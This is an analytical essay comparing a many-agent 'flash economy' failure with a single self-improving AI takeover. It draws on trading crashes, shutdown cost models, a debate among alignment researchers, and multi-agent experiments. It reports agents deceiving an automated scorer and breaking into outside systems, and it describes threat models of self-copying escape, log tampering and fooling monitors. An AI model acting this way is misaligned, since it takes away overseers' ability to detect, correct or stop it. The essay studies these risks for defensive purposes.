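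Governments might not react to a flash economy in the same way. Martin contrasts nuclear weapons with fossil fuel. Countries have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 because the harm is immediate and they have seen it before. But they kept burning more fossil fuel after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s, because the benefits were immediate and much of the harm fell later and on other people. A flash economy looks more like fossil fuel. The attack on Hugging Face gave the public nothing it would miss if OpenAI stopped, whereas shutting down the DAOs would take away people's food and houses.

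A secret takeover from inside a laboratory would be more like a nuclear explosion, but without an earlier one to learn from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks the July attack may be the closest people get to such a precedent. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she called it possibly "the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A later group that tried to hide from people might leave much less evidence, and a company might keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

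Cotra expected in August 2026 that within about six months, leading agents would be able to run a secret, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's defences and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. If the group eventually controlled the company and then seized power outside it, a failure that began with many agents would end much like a singleton takeover.

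Smaller warnings have kept appearing since July, partly because people started looking for them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its models breaking into real companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own test. These findings make it less likely that the attack on Hugging Face will be the last visible incident of any kind. They are weaker evidence against Cotra's view, which is about agents that deliberately hide from people.

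CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if the problem remains unresolved. This should prevent another eight-week delay like the one before July, but only if the next group of agents does something OpenAI can detect.

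## Until when could each be stopped or undone?

To recover from a failure, people would have to pause the work (as OpenAI now plans to do automatically), repair the damage, and regain control, meaning the power to decide what the systems do next. They might manage one of these without the others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that causes a widespread blackout. Engineers might stop the faulty software within minutes, but that would not bring back anyone who died in a hospital without power.

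Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path back. They suggest grading each case by its severity and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). In a "bounded" loss of control, people can still contain the damage, though perhaps only with great sacrifices. A "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The flash economy and the singleton takeover both end in a strict loss of control, but at some point in each story people could still contain it.

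### Two points of no return

In the brain-in-a-box story, the takeover becomes irreversible once the system has gone through its intelligence explosion. Until then it runs on the laboratory's computers, which the laboratory can turn off. But the last chance to stop it may come earlier if the system secretly copies itself to computers elsewhere, as in Yudkowsky's example, because turning off the laboratory's machines would then stop only one copy. People could lose control this way in an afternoon, before anyone had been hurt.

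The flash economy has no single moment like this, because the DAOs become harder to attack and harder to live without over many months. The point of no return probably falls around the nuclear disarmament at the start of year two. Until then, a government willing to accept terrible losses could still destroy the facilities. People become certain of the danger only some months later, and the worst damage to farmland, water and air comes later still.

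People's dependence on the factories might prevent a shutdown even if nobody defended the factories. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a slower version in which some people ask their governments to close the automated companies. The governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they do nothing.

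Dependence also gets harder to reverse with time. If robot farms feed a tenth of a city, the city could probably shut them down and import food instead. If they feed nearly everyone and the old farms closed years ago, shutting down the robot farms would cause a famine, because new farmers would need land, seed, equipment and at least one growing season.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Two automated trading failures, neither involving advanced AI, show how people have stopped and undone damage that happened faster than anyone could follow.

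The first was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in the US stock market. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released that September. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, it started a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price (report quoted in Marron, 2010, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*). An earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

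High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their risk. In the same three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many presumably with one another. Their trading raised the total volume, so the company's program sold even faster.

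This did not require any software to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders kept to the same pattern while prices collapsed. The fast intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until trading reopened with an auction. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Prices steadied and then rose. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash,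 say regulators*, the company's program went on selling until 2:51. The exchange had therefore ended the fall in E-mini prices without stopping or knowing about the program that set it off.

Share prices fell along with the E-mini. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told Congress that the Dow Jones index was down 3.9 percent at 2:42 and 9.16 percent at 2:47. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2 percent. Some shares fell much further. One that had opened above $40 sold for a cent, because the only remaining offer to buy it was a placeholder that nobody had expected a seller to accept.

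Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges agreed to cancel these trades after the market closed, almost five months before the regulators published their explanation of the crash. But someone who had sold at 59 percent below the 2:40 price got nothing back.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The second failure began inside one company, Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight installed new software in July 2012, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

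Power Peg was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the program. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after customers' orders had been filled. Over roughly 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

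Knight owned all the servers and could have disconnected them at any time. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technical team looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. The five-second pause in 2010 worked partly because it didn't require anyone to find the cause first.

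Most of Knight's trades stood, probably because exchanges cancel trades for having absurd prices, not for being mistakes. In 2010 they cancelled only trades at least 60 percent away from an earlier price. The SEC lists just 37 stocks in which Knight's trading accompanied a price move of more than 10 percent. An accidental purchase at a reasonable price looks like any other purchase, and the seller has done nothing wrong.

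Knight regained control of its systems but did not get its money back, and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following year. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. That rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls against this kind of error.

### What people need in order to undo something

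The exchanges could undo the worst trades of May 2010 because they had a place where trading could be halted, a record of what had happened, an earlier price to return to, and the authority to enforce their decision.

| What made reversal possible in 2010 | Flash economy | Single hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| A central venue where one halt stops the activity | None, because DAOs can deal with one another directly | The laboratory's computers, until a copy gets out |
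| A ledger of every trade | Records of payments, but perhaps not of who is behind them or why | The laboratory's logs, unless the system alters them |
| A reference price from just before the crash | None that still means much after several months | An earlier version of the model, though not of the outside world |
| An authority that everyone obeys | None that covers every country | The company's managers, until the system can defy them |

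Of these, the central venue did the most to stop the fall. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic platform, so a five-second pause there stopped all trading in the contract. Shares trade on many exchanges, and when their prices fell quickly, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in them, but other exchanges did not have to. According to Schapiro, some people thought this drove orders elsewhere and left fewer buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers. A regulator who halted one marketplace for DAOs might only move their business to another.

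The records would also be less useful. Even if every GasCoin payment appeared in a public ledger, a regulator would still have to find out who controlled each account. In one of Critch's slower stories, auditors learn little about the automated companies because the companies have stopped using ordinary money. Smart contracts also pay out automatically, so there may be no bank that a court could order to return the funds.

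Finding an earlier state to restore would be harder still. Prices from 2:40 were a fair guide to what shares were worth at 3:00. But after six months of a flash economy, cancelling the contract for a free house would mean evicting the family that had moved into it. Rival builders would have gone out of business, and everyone would have spent money they earned from DAOs.

A laboratory with a hostile system starts with all four advantages but could lose them almost at once if a copy escaped, whereas a flash economy never has most of them. Knight's case suggests that having them isn't enough. The company controlled its servers and had records of every order, but nobody was ready to disconnect the system before they understood the fault.

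### Harm that nobody can roll back

Even a perfect record cannot help if the harm is irreversible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) formalizes this as a mathematical result. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but their monograph presents only their own views.

They suppose that the operator of an AI agent can pay for three kinds of protection: review that detects and blocks harmful actions, systems that reverse them afterwards, and prevention that makes some irreversible actions impossible. In a simplified form, the remaining harm is

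H = R e^(−ac₁ − bc₂) + X(1 − c₃)

where R is the recoverable harm and X the irreversible harm. The amounts of review and reversal are c₁ and c₂, the positive numbers a and b measure how well they work, and c₃ is the share of irreversible actions that prevention rules out. More review and better reversal can bring the first term as close to zero as the operator likes, but they have no effect on the second.

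In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the operator wants the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases to stay below $2,500. A catastrophe has a 0.59 percent chance of happening and costs at least $50,000. Catastrophes therefore make up 59 percent of those worst cases, so the average loss in them is at least $29,500, however much the operator spends on review and reversal. The cheapest design that meets this limit prevents about 99 percent of the irreversible actions, even though prevention is the most expensive of the three protections per unit. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are only illustrative.

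The result assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. A person could refuse to approve an irreversible payment, but Nagaraj and Lee count a separate approval process outside the agent's control as prevention rather than review. Their result is therefore partly a matter of definition, though it is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to let agents act freely and correct their mistakes later.

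A second result is that the probability of an eventual catastrophe is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervening while the agents are running. That probability depends only on the rate at which irreversible events arise, which the result assumes no such policy can change. If the rate were 1 percent a month, for example, the probability of a catastrophe within five years would be about 45 percent. Under this assumption, hiring more people to watch the agents would not change that probability, but halving the rate would reduce it to about 26 percent.

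Critch's story contains several steps that would be hard or impossible to undo. Nobody can take back published software, and countries that have given up their nuclear weapons cannot quickly rebuild them while drones are threatening their leaders. For a single system, the most important such step may be the escape of the first copy. People could prevent any of these steps beforehand, but even a good alarm would be of little use if it sounded an hour afterwards.

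### When is a shutdown worth the cost?

Suppose a government can still shut down a dangerous group of AI systems, but isn't sure that it should. A simple rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the shutdown. The government should therefore act once p is greater than C/L.

Closing the DAOs becomes more expensive as more people rely on them for work, housing and food. Suppose the cost of closing them, C, starts at $1 billion, mostly in lost business, and doubles every month. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, which is several years of the world's economic output.

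| Months since release | Cost of a shutdown | Probability of catastrophe that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.0001% |
| 6 | $64 billion | 0.006% |
| 12 | $4.1 trillion | 0.4% |
| 15 | $33 trillion | 3.3% |
| 18 | $262 trillion | 26% |

A government that put the probability at 1 percent should be willing to act at any time in the first 13 months, but not after that. If it put the probability at 10 percent, it would have until month 16. The tenfold higher probability adds only about three months because the cost of acting increases tenfold in that time. Valuing the loss ten times as highly would make the same difference. But if ministers take six months to agree, they need a probability 64 times as high to justify the same decision.

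A flash economy would be hard to stop even if everyone involved behaved sensibly, perhaps because the DAOs become harder to close as the evidence of danger grows. In the early months a shutdown would disrupt little, but the DAOs look like harmless brokers, and few officials would close them over a danger they put at one in a million. By the time the evidence is convincing, so many people depend on the DAOs that closing them could look worse than taking the risk.

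The rule also assumes that a shutdown would work. If a shutdown succeeds with probability s and costs the same whether or not it works, the government should act when s × p × L > C. Dependence raises C, and the DAOs' defences lower s. At month 15 in the example, a shutdown with a 10 percent chance of success would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were above 33 percent. Once the facilities are too strong to attack, s is close to zero and the government has no reason to try, even if it is certain of disaster.

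A single system inside a laboratory is different because hardly anyone depends on it yet. Suppose closing the project would cost $10 billion at any time before the system escapes. By the simple rule, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would justify closing it.

In practice the laboratory would have little reason to stop the project. The system may have passed every safety test, and the laboratory's managers may sincerely believe the risk is near zero. If they applied a threshold this low, they would also have to stop almost every ambitious project they ever started, which would cost far more than $10 billion in total. Closing one project would also remove only part of the danger if a rival was a few months behind.

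Even then, the company and the public would weigh the costs differently. If closing the project reduced the probability of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the benefit to the world would be $1 trillion in this example. A company that counted only a ten-thousandth of the loss as its own would value that benefit at $100 million, so it would not give up $10 billion to get it. The cost of stopping stays low throughout, but at some point s suddenly falls to almost zero, and the laboratory may not notice when this happens.

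### Are many actors easier to stop than one?

Many AI-run units might be easier to stop than a singleton because they have no common plan to resist being stopped. The pause in May 2010 kept traders' computers from trading E-mini contracts, and none of those computers was trying to keep the crash going. A DAO might even help a government shut down the DAO's competitors. A hostile singleton, by contrast, would use all its abilities to stay in control.

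Partial success also helps more against many separate units than against a single system. A government that closed half the DAOs might slow construction and save some farmland, and the remaining DAOs might struggle without their suppliers. Destroying half the copies of a single hostile system could achieve very little if the remaining copies shared its goals and could replace those destroyed.

The opposite argument is that nobody can order all the units to stop. If a government had to close 60 DAOs one by one, and each attempt had an independent 95 percent chance of success, it would have about a 5 percent chance of closing them all. The survivors would have fewer competitors, and anyone could start new DAOs with the free software. Other governments might not cooperate, because they could grow rich by hosting the DAOs.

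The DAOs don't need a common plan to resist, either. The three that build factories fortify themselves against one another, and those defences also keep people out. They have already made one agreement to avoid a damaging fight, and they might make another if a government threatened them all. The strongest resistance could come from people who would lose their food and homes if the DAOs were shut down. In Critch's scenario, governments are unwilling to fight a civil war against them.

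The market failures only partly support each side. The E-mini crash involved many independent traders and stopped within seconds, but only because they all used one exchange. Knight had a single owner who could order a stop, but stopping took 45 minutes. OpenAI was also slow to stop its agents in July 2026, although it owned them all. A single owner helps only if that owner notices the problem and is willing to act.

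A single system is probably easier to stop early on, when one company can do it with one decision. A flash economy would be harder to stop completely, but for several more months people could still reduce the harm by closing some of the DAOs. After the point of no return, people might fare slightly better among several rival DAOs than under one hostile ruler, because a DAO can sometimes gain from helping people against its rivals. But people would need something to offer, and by then the DAOs could probably make or take almost anything they wanted.

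## Would aligning each system to its owner prevent both?

How the DAOs would use that much power depends on whose wishes they serve. Aligning each AI with its own owner would remove the usual cause of a singleton takeover, because a system that shares its laboratory's goals has no reason to hide its aims or secretly copy itself elsewhere. The laboratory's owners could still use an obedient system to seize power themselves.

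The answer is less clear for a flash economy. In 2021, several researchers argued about this question in the comments under Critch's post, mostly using the slower production web as their example.

### Do the companies fail their owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the automated managers and DAOs cause the deaths of their own users and owners, who did not want this. If researchers knew how to align one system with one person, these systems would not behave this way, so Kosoy did not see why a new kind of alignment research was needed.

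Kosoy did allow for two problems that arise only with many systems. Systems that serve different people might ruin something all those people need, as fishing fleets can overfish a shared sea. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and would lose if safety made them less capable. Kosoy suspected that safety would always reduce capability somewhat, and that aligned systems would therefore need a large head start.

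Critch asked which decision in the stories showed that a system was badly misaligned with its owner. Christiano replied that the stories gave little detail about individual decisions, and asked why a company whose AI worked for its shareholders would try to maximise production at all. An aligned company would also automate its work, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its earnings, but it would hand over its wealth when the shareholders asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive that foresaw the disaster would tell the board.

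Another commenter objected that real companies try to raise their share price, which is not the same as helping their shareholders. A company can become more valuable by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. A company might order an AI that pursued the share price above everything else, and that AI would not be aligned with the shareholders in Christiano's sense.

### When the board stops checking

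Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, not 1. If an AI had a 99.99 percent chance of making each decision acceptably, it would make about a hundred bad decisions in every million. A company could survive these if they were only overpriced orders, but it might not if they were irreversible.

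Critch then described how a well-aligned AI chief executive could drift from its board's wishes. At first the AI meets the board regularly to learn what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, and it loses customers to rivals that hold fewer of them, so the board tells the AI to act without meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can arrange it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the directors eventually cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining among the boards, since each AI was following its instructions.

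Christiano considered such an AI clearly misaligned. An AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. So is an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, even though it knows that its other actions will lead to its owner's death.

One commenter suggested the two were imagining different kinds of checks. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition caused most of the harm by making even a two-day delay unacceptable. If the checks took a large fraction of the effort spent training the AI, it was already badly misaligned.

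Christiano's description fits the end of the story better, because no board wants its members to die. Critch's account is compatible with it and explains why a board might accept such an AI. They disagreed more about what researchers should do. Critch thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want, so a new researcher would achieve more by studying how companies and countries can reach agreements. Christiano thought alignment research was the easiest way to keep safe AI competitive. Kosoy added that if people could align single systems, they could ask those systems to design more cooperative ones.

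### Can people afford to compete?

Critch worried that organisations with no plan except to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also cared about people. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if an owner saves 95 percent of their income while the average is 99 percent, their share of the economy will have fallen by only about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

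Christiano did not say how the economy grows in this example. In the simplest model, everyone earns the same return r on their wealth and continuously reinvests a fixed share s of that income. Wealth after a time t is then

W(t) = W(0) e^(srt)

When the average owner has become 10,000 times as rich, someone who saves 95 percent has become about 6,900 times as rich (10,000^(0.95/0.99)). Their share of the economy has fallen by 31 percent, so Christiano's estimate of "about half" is too high in this model. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold to halve their share. Christiano's figure is closer if people instead save 95 or 99 percent of their whole wealth each time the economy doubles, which reduces the share by 42 percent. The simplest model therefore supports Christiano's argument more strongly than his estimate does.

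| Share of income saved | Growth in wealth | Remaining share of the economy, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

These figures leave out the early years, when few people could live on 5 percent of their income. Suppose people start by spending three quarters of what their property earns and never raise their spending above that initial amount, while everyone else still saves 99 percent. The people's share falls to 33 percent of its original size by the time the economy has grown tenfold, but only to 27 percent by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. Nearly all the loss comes early, which supports Critch's view that ignoring human values could be an advantage at first. The people still end up about 2,700 times as rich as they began.

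People would keep this wealth only if their property were secure. Christiano thought competition was most likely to cause harm through war or insecure property rights, and that war could take away property much faster than differences in saving would.

The example also assumes that everyone earns the same return, but Critch's board meetings would reduce a company's return by slowing it down. If supervision made the company grow 1 percent more slowly than its rivals, it would lose about 9 percent of its share by the time they had grown 10,000-fold. If supervision halved its growth rate, it would lose 99 percent. Companies might therefore have plenty of money to feed people but be under too much competitive pressure to spend much time asking them what they want. This makes the slowdown from checking an AI more important than the savings rate.

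### Would honest advisers stop the race?

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that Critch's stories would require an extreme failure to align individual systems, in governments as well as companies. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion of output, and China more than $14 trillion. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing imminent human extinction. Honest, superintelligent AI advisers would warn leaders that an uncontrolled race was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

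Shulman thought these powers were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to give up some growth without falling behind smaller rivals. Inside each country, the advisers would also help the government detect and stop any AI company that tried to overthrow it. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but thought they probably would not. Shulman therefore thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its owner would remove most of the risk.

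Another commenter replied with a version of Critch's flash war in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that try to help but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend threats of automatic retaliation, which they expect to keep the peace. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too quickly for people to stop it. These systems could be aligned by Christiano's definition, like the assistant who buys the wrong fruit for an employer.

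Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems, since an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to predict that its strategy might lead to disaster. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the systems because the systems had performed well at other things. Once a war had begun, leaders might also fear that taking back control would slow them down and could make them lose. This is perhaps the strongest example in the exchange of how well-meaning systems could still cause a catastrophe together.

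Martin describes a similar automated war, in which AI systems represent their operators well but misjudge one another and their own chances of winning. But Martin assumes that the operators cannot order the systems to stand down, which is a failure of intent alignment. If the systems obeyed such an order, the war would continue only if the leaders wanted it to or realised their mistake too late.

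Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers can prevent it. A flash economy, which begins with software that anyone can copy, comes close to that world.

The idea of aligning each system with its owner is also harder to apply to a DAO than to an ordinary company, because a DAO may have no clear owner. The developer who started it might count as the owner, but might also have lost interest or given up the ability to change its instructions. If a DAO has no owner, it would have nobody in particular to warn, even if it were honest.

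### What changes when it all happens in a year?

Shulman's argument depends on governments having time to listen to their advisers and make an agreement. In a flash economy, an adviser might foresee the danger within a month, but officials would still have to believe the warning, persuade other countries and agree on how to detect cheating. By then the DAOs would be doing business with almost every major company, so some of each country's largest employers would be urging its government not to negotiate.

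In the slower story, people have to keep making bad decisions for much longer. Suppose that, with honest advice, governments have a 30 percent chance each year of agreeing to stop. The chance that they fail to agree is then 70 percent over one year, but only about 3 percent over ten. This makes honest advisers look far more useful against the production web than against the flash economy. The real difference would probably be smaller, because governments that refuse to act one year often have the same reasons for refusing the next.

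Martin argues that slowing the takeoff reduces the risk less with many systems than with one. Slower progress gives the makers of a single system more time to find its faults and other laboratories more time to catch up. Many competing companies may keep using dangerous systems no matter how much time they have. But extra time should help more if honest AI advisers explain the danger and help countries reach an agreement. In the multipolar case, slowing down and aligning each system could make each other more effective.

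### A team that builds the wrong program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that behave well alone still do so in a group, which is a much smaller version of the problem. It compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran the same model and shared the same goals. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided it into eight parts, and the other eight wrote the code. The experiment used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model in each setup.

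In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so even a program that caught only the required 27, with no false alarms, would cost $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and meeting the cost limit.

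Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, showed the largest gap. Its teams wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the programs it wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the remaining two models.

In a second task, the teams recommended news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The teams again did worse on safety, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer could not have predicted how safely a model's teams would do one task from the model's general ability or its result on the other task.

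Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This statistical association does not prove the cause, and an AI model labelled the agents' behaviour. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

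Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than more likely to test the program. The two together raised it by 32 points and were the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

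These results support Critch's claim that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. None of the agents had a hostile role or a rival to beat, yet the teams produced programs that were worse for patients. The teams may not have failed their owner, though, because the owner had also asked for low costs. Srinivasan and colleagues judged the teams against the choice a single agent tended to make, which was the safer one.

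### One agent for each user

A flash economy has many owners who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this situation in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios where several people had to share something. In some trials each person had their own agent, and in others a single coordinating agent served everyone. The researchers tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

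The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value of the completed work relative to the best possible plan. The third shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and for whom the clinic found a new slot for the patient they displaced.

| What the users shared | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
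|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI research jobs | 30% | 64% |
| Limited time to test and merge code before a deadline | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had received the message in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Of the Opus 5 trials that had failed, 73 percent succeeded when that agent had to read its messages before ordering, compared with about 46 percent when simply rerun.

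Agents were often less likely to act in larger groups. As groups sharing the research budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups with such interference usually completed more valuable work overall, though the users whose jobs were stopped may have objected.

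Separate agents sometimes do better than a coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's. The instructions told each agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to use information from other callers, and to book the appointment before ending the call. For the research budget, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value helped groups of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but groups of sixteen still fell short.

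Kosoy and Christiano would call some of these failures ordinary misalignment or incompetence. An agent that never acts doesn't help its own user, and more than half of the Claude teams in the meal and travel setting made at least one unsupported claim about a person. But a group can also lose valuable work when each agent puts its own user's jobs first, which is closer to Critch's concern.

Neither experiment shows that such groups would cause a catastrophe. The agents worked on short, simulated tasks and had no opportunity to seize power. Many of the groups in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment failed because they did too little, whereas the DAOs in a flash economy cooperate well enough to outbuild every government. The sepsis teams are a closer comparison because they finished the job while each member left its dangers for the others to handle. But the harm came from a poor choice between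 two goals, and the team's owner could have rejected the program.

The remedies would also be hard to apply to a whole economy. A company can put one agent in charge of safety because it owns the team. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader may not be available when different people's agents meet in a shared workspace. In Critch's story, nobody owns all the DAOs, and an AI with enough authority to lead them would be close to a singleton. If that AI were misaligned, aligning every DAO with its owner might not help.

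## Which safeguards work against one and not the other?

Putting one AI in charge of all the DAOs might prevent a flash economy, but it would bring the world closer to a singleton. Several other safeguards reduce one danger while increasing the other, and some affect only one of the two.

| Safeguard | Against many AI-run units | Against one self-improving system |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated markets | Help if most units trade inside them | Little help, because the system need not trade |
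| Circuit breakers and rate limits | Slow or stop cascades, unless activity moves elsewhere | No effect on research inside a laboratory |
| Registered identities, reputations and bonds | Make units traceable and cheating expensive | Little help once the system can defy the courts |
| Variety among models | Makes it less likely that all units fail together | Gives the system rivals, but adds chances that one model is dangerous |
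| Tests of each model | Miss dangers that arise only in groups | Help if they come early and the system isn't hiding its aims |
| Security of model weights | Little help once the software is public | Hinders theft and escape, but protects the leader's lead |
| Limits on using new models for AI research | Hard to enforce on thousands of small units | Slow self-improvement directly |
| Slower growth in capabilities | Helps if the danger depends on a jump in ability | Helps |
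| Incident reporting | Helps people connect scattered evidence | Helps if the laboratory notices the incident |
| Better alignment | Helps, but may not be enough | Removes the usual cause of a takeover |

### Rules for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* has the most detailed plan for dealing with many AI-run units. It proposes that agents trade only inside specially designed markets, with four layers of protection. Market rules limit what agents can do to one another, and safety standards determine which agents may enter. Monitoring is meant to detect dangers the rules don't cover. Outside the market, governments and insurers assign liability, set premiums according to risk and make international agreements.

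None of the four layers has to be perfect. If each misses a tenth of dangerous events, for unrelated reasons, only one event in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if every layer relies on the same AI monitor, an agent that fools the monitor gets past every layer, and as many as one dangerous event in ten could get through.

Insulation separates the market from the open internet, banks and infrastructure such as power grids. Agents get outside information only through approved channels, and people check payments, messages and code before they take effect in the real world. Under these rules, Critch's DAOs could not have emailed companies or bought shares without approval.

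An agent that can't influence the outside world isn't much use to its owner, but every useful channel is also a possible way out. Approvals could also become unmanageable. If each one takes two minutes, a person can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so a market with a million important actions a day would need more than 4,000 reviewers. A capable group of agents might manipulate the reviewers or deliberately flood them with requests.

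Every agent would also need a registered cryptographic identity, tied to a person or company legally responsible for it and any agents it creates. A DAO with no owner could not join, and anonymous news sites would be harder to run. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests a similar universal ID, modelled on computers' internet addresses.

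An agent that broke the rules could lose its identity and with it the right to trade. Agents might also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Bonds deter cheating only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. If overseers catch one cheat in ten, deterring a fraud worth $1 million takes a bond of more than $10 million. No bond would deter a system that expected to end up in control of everything, because it would then control the money too.

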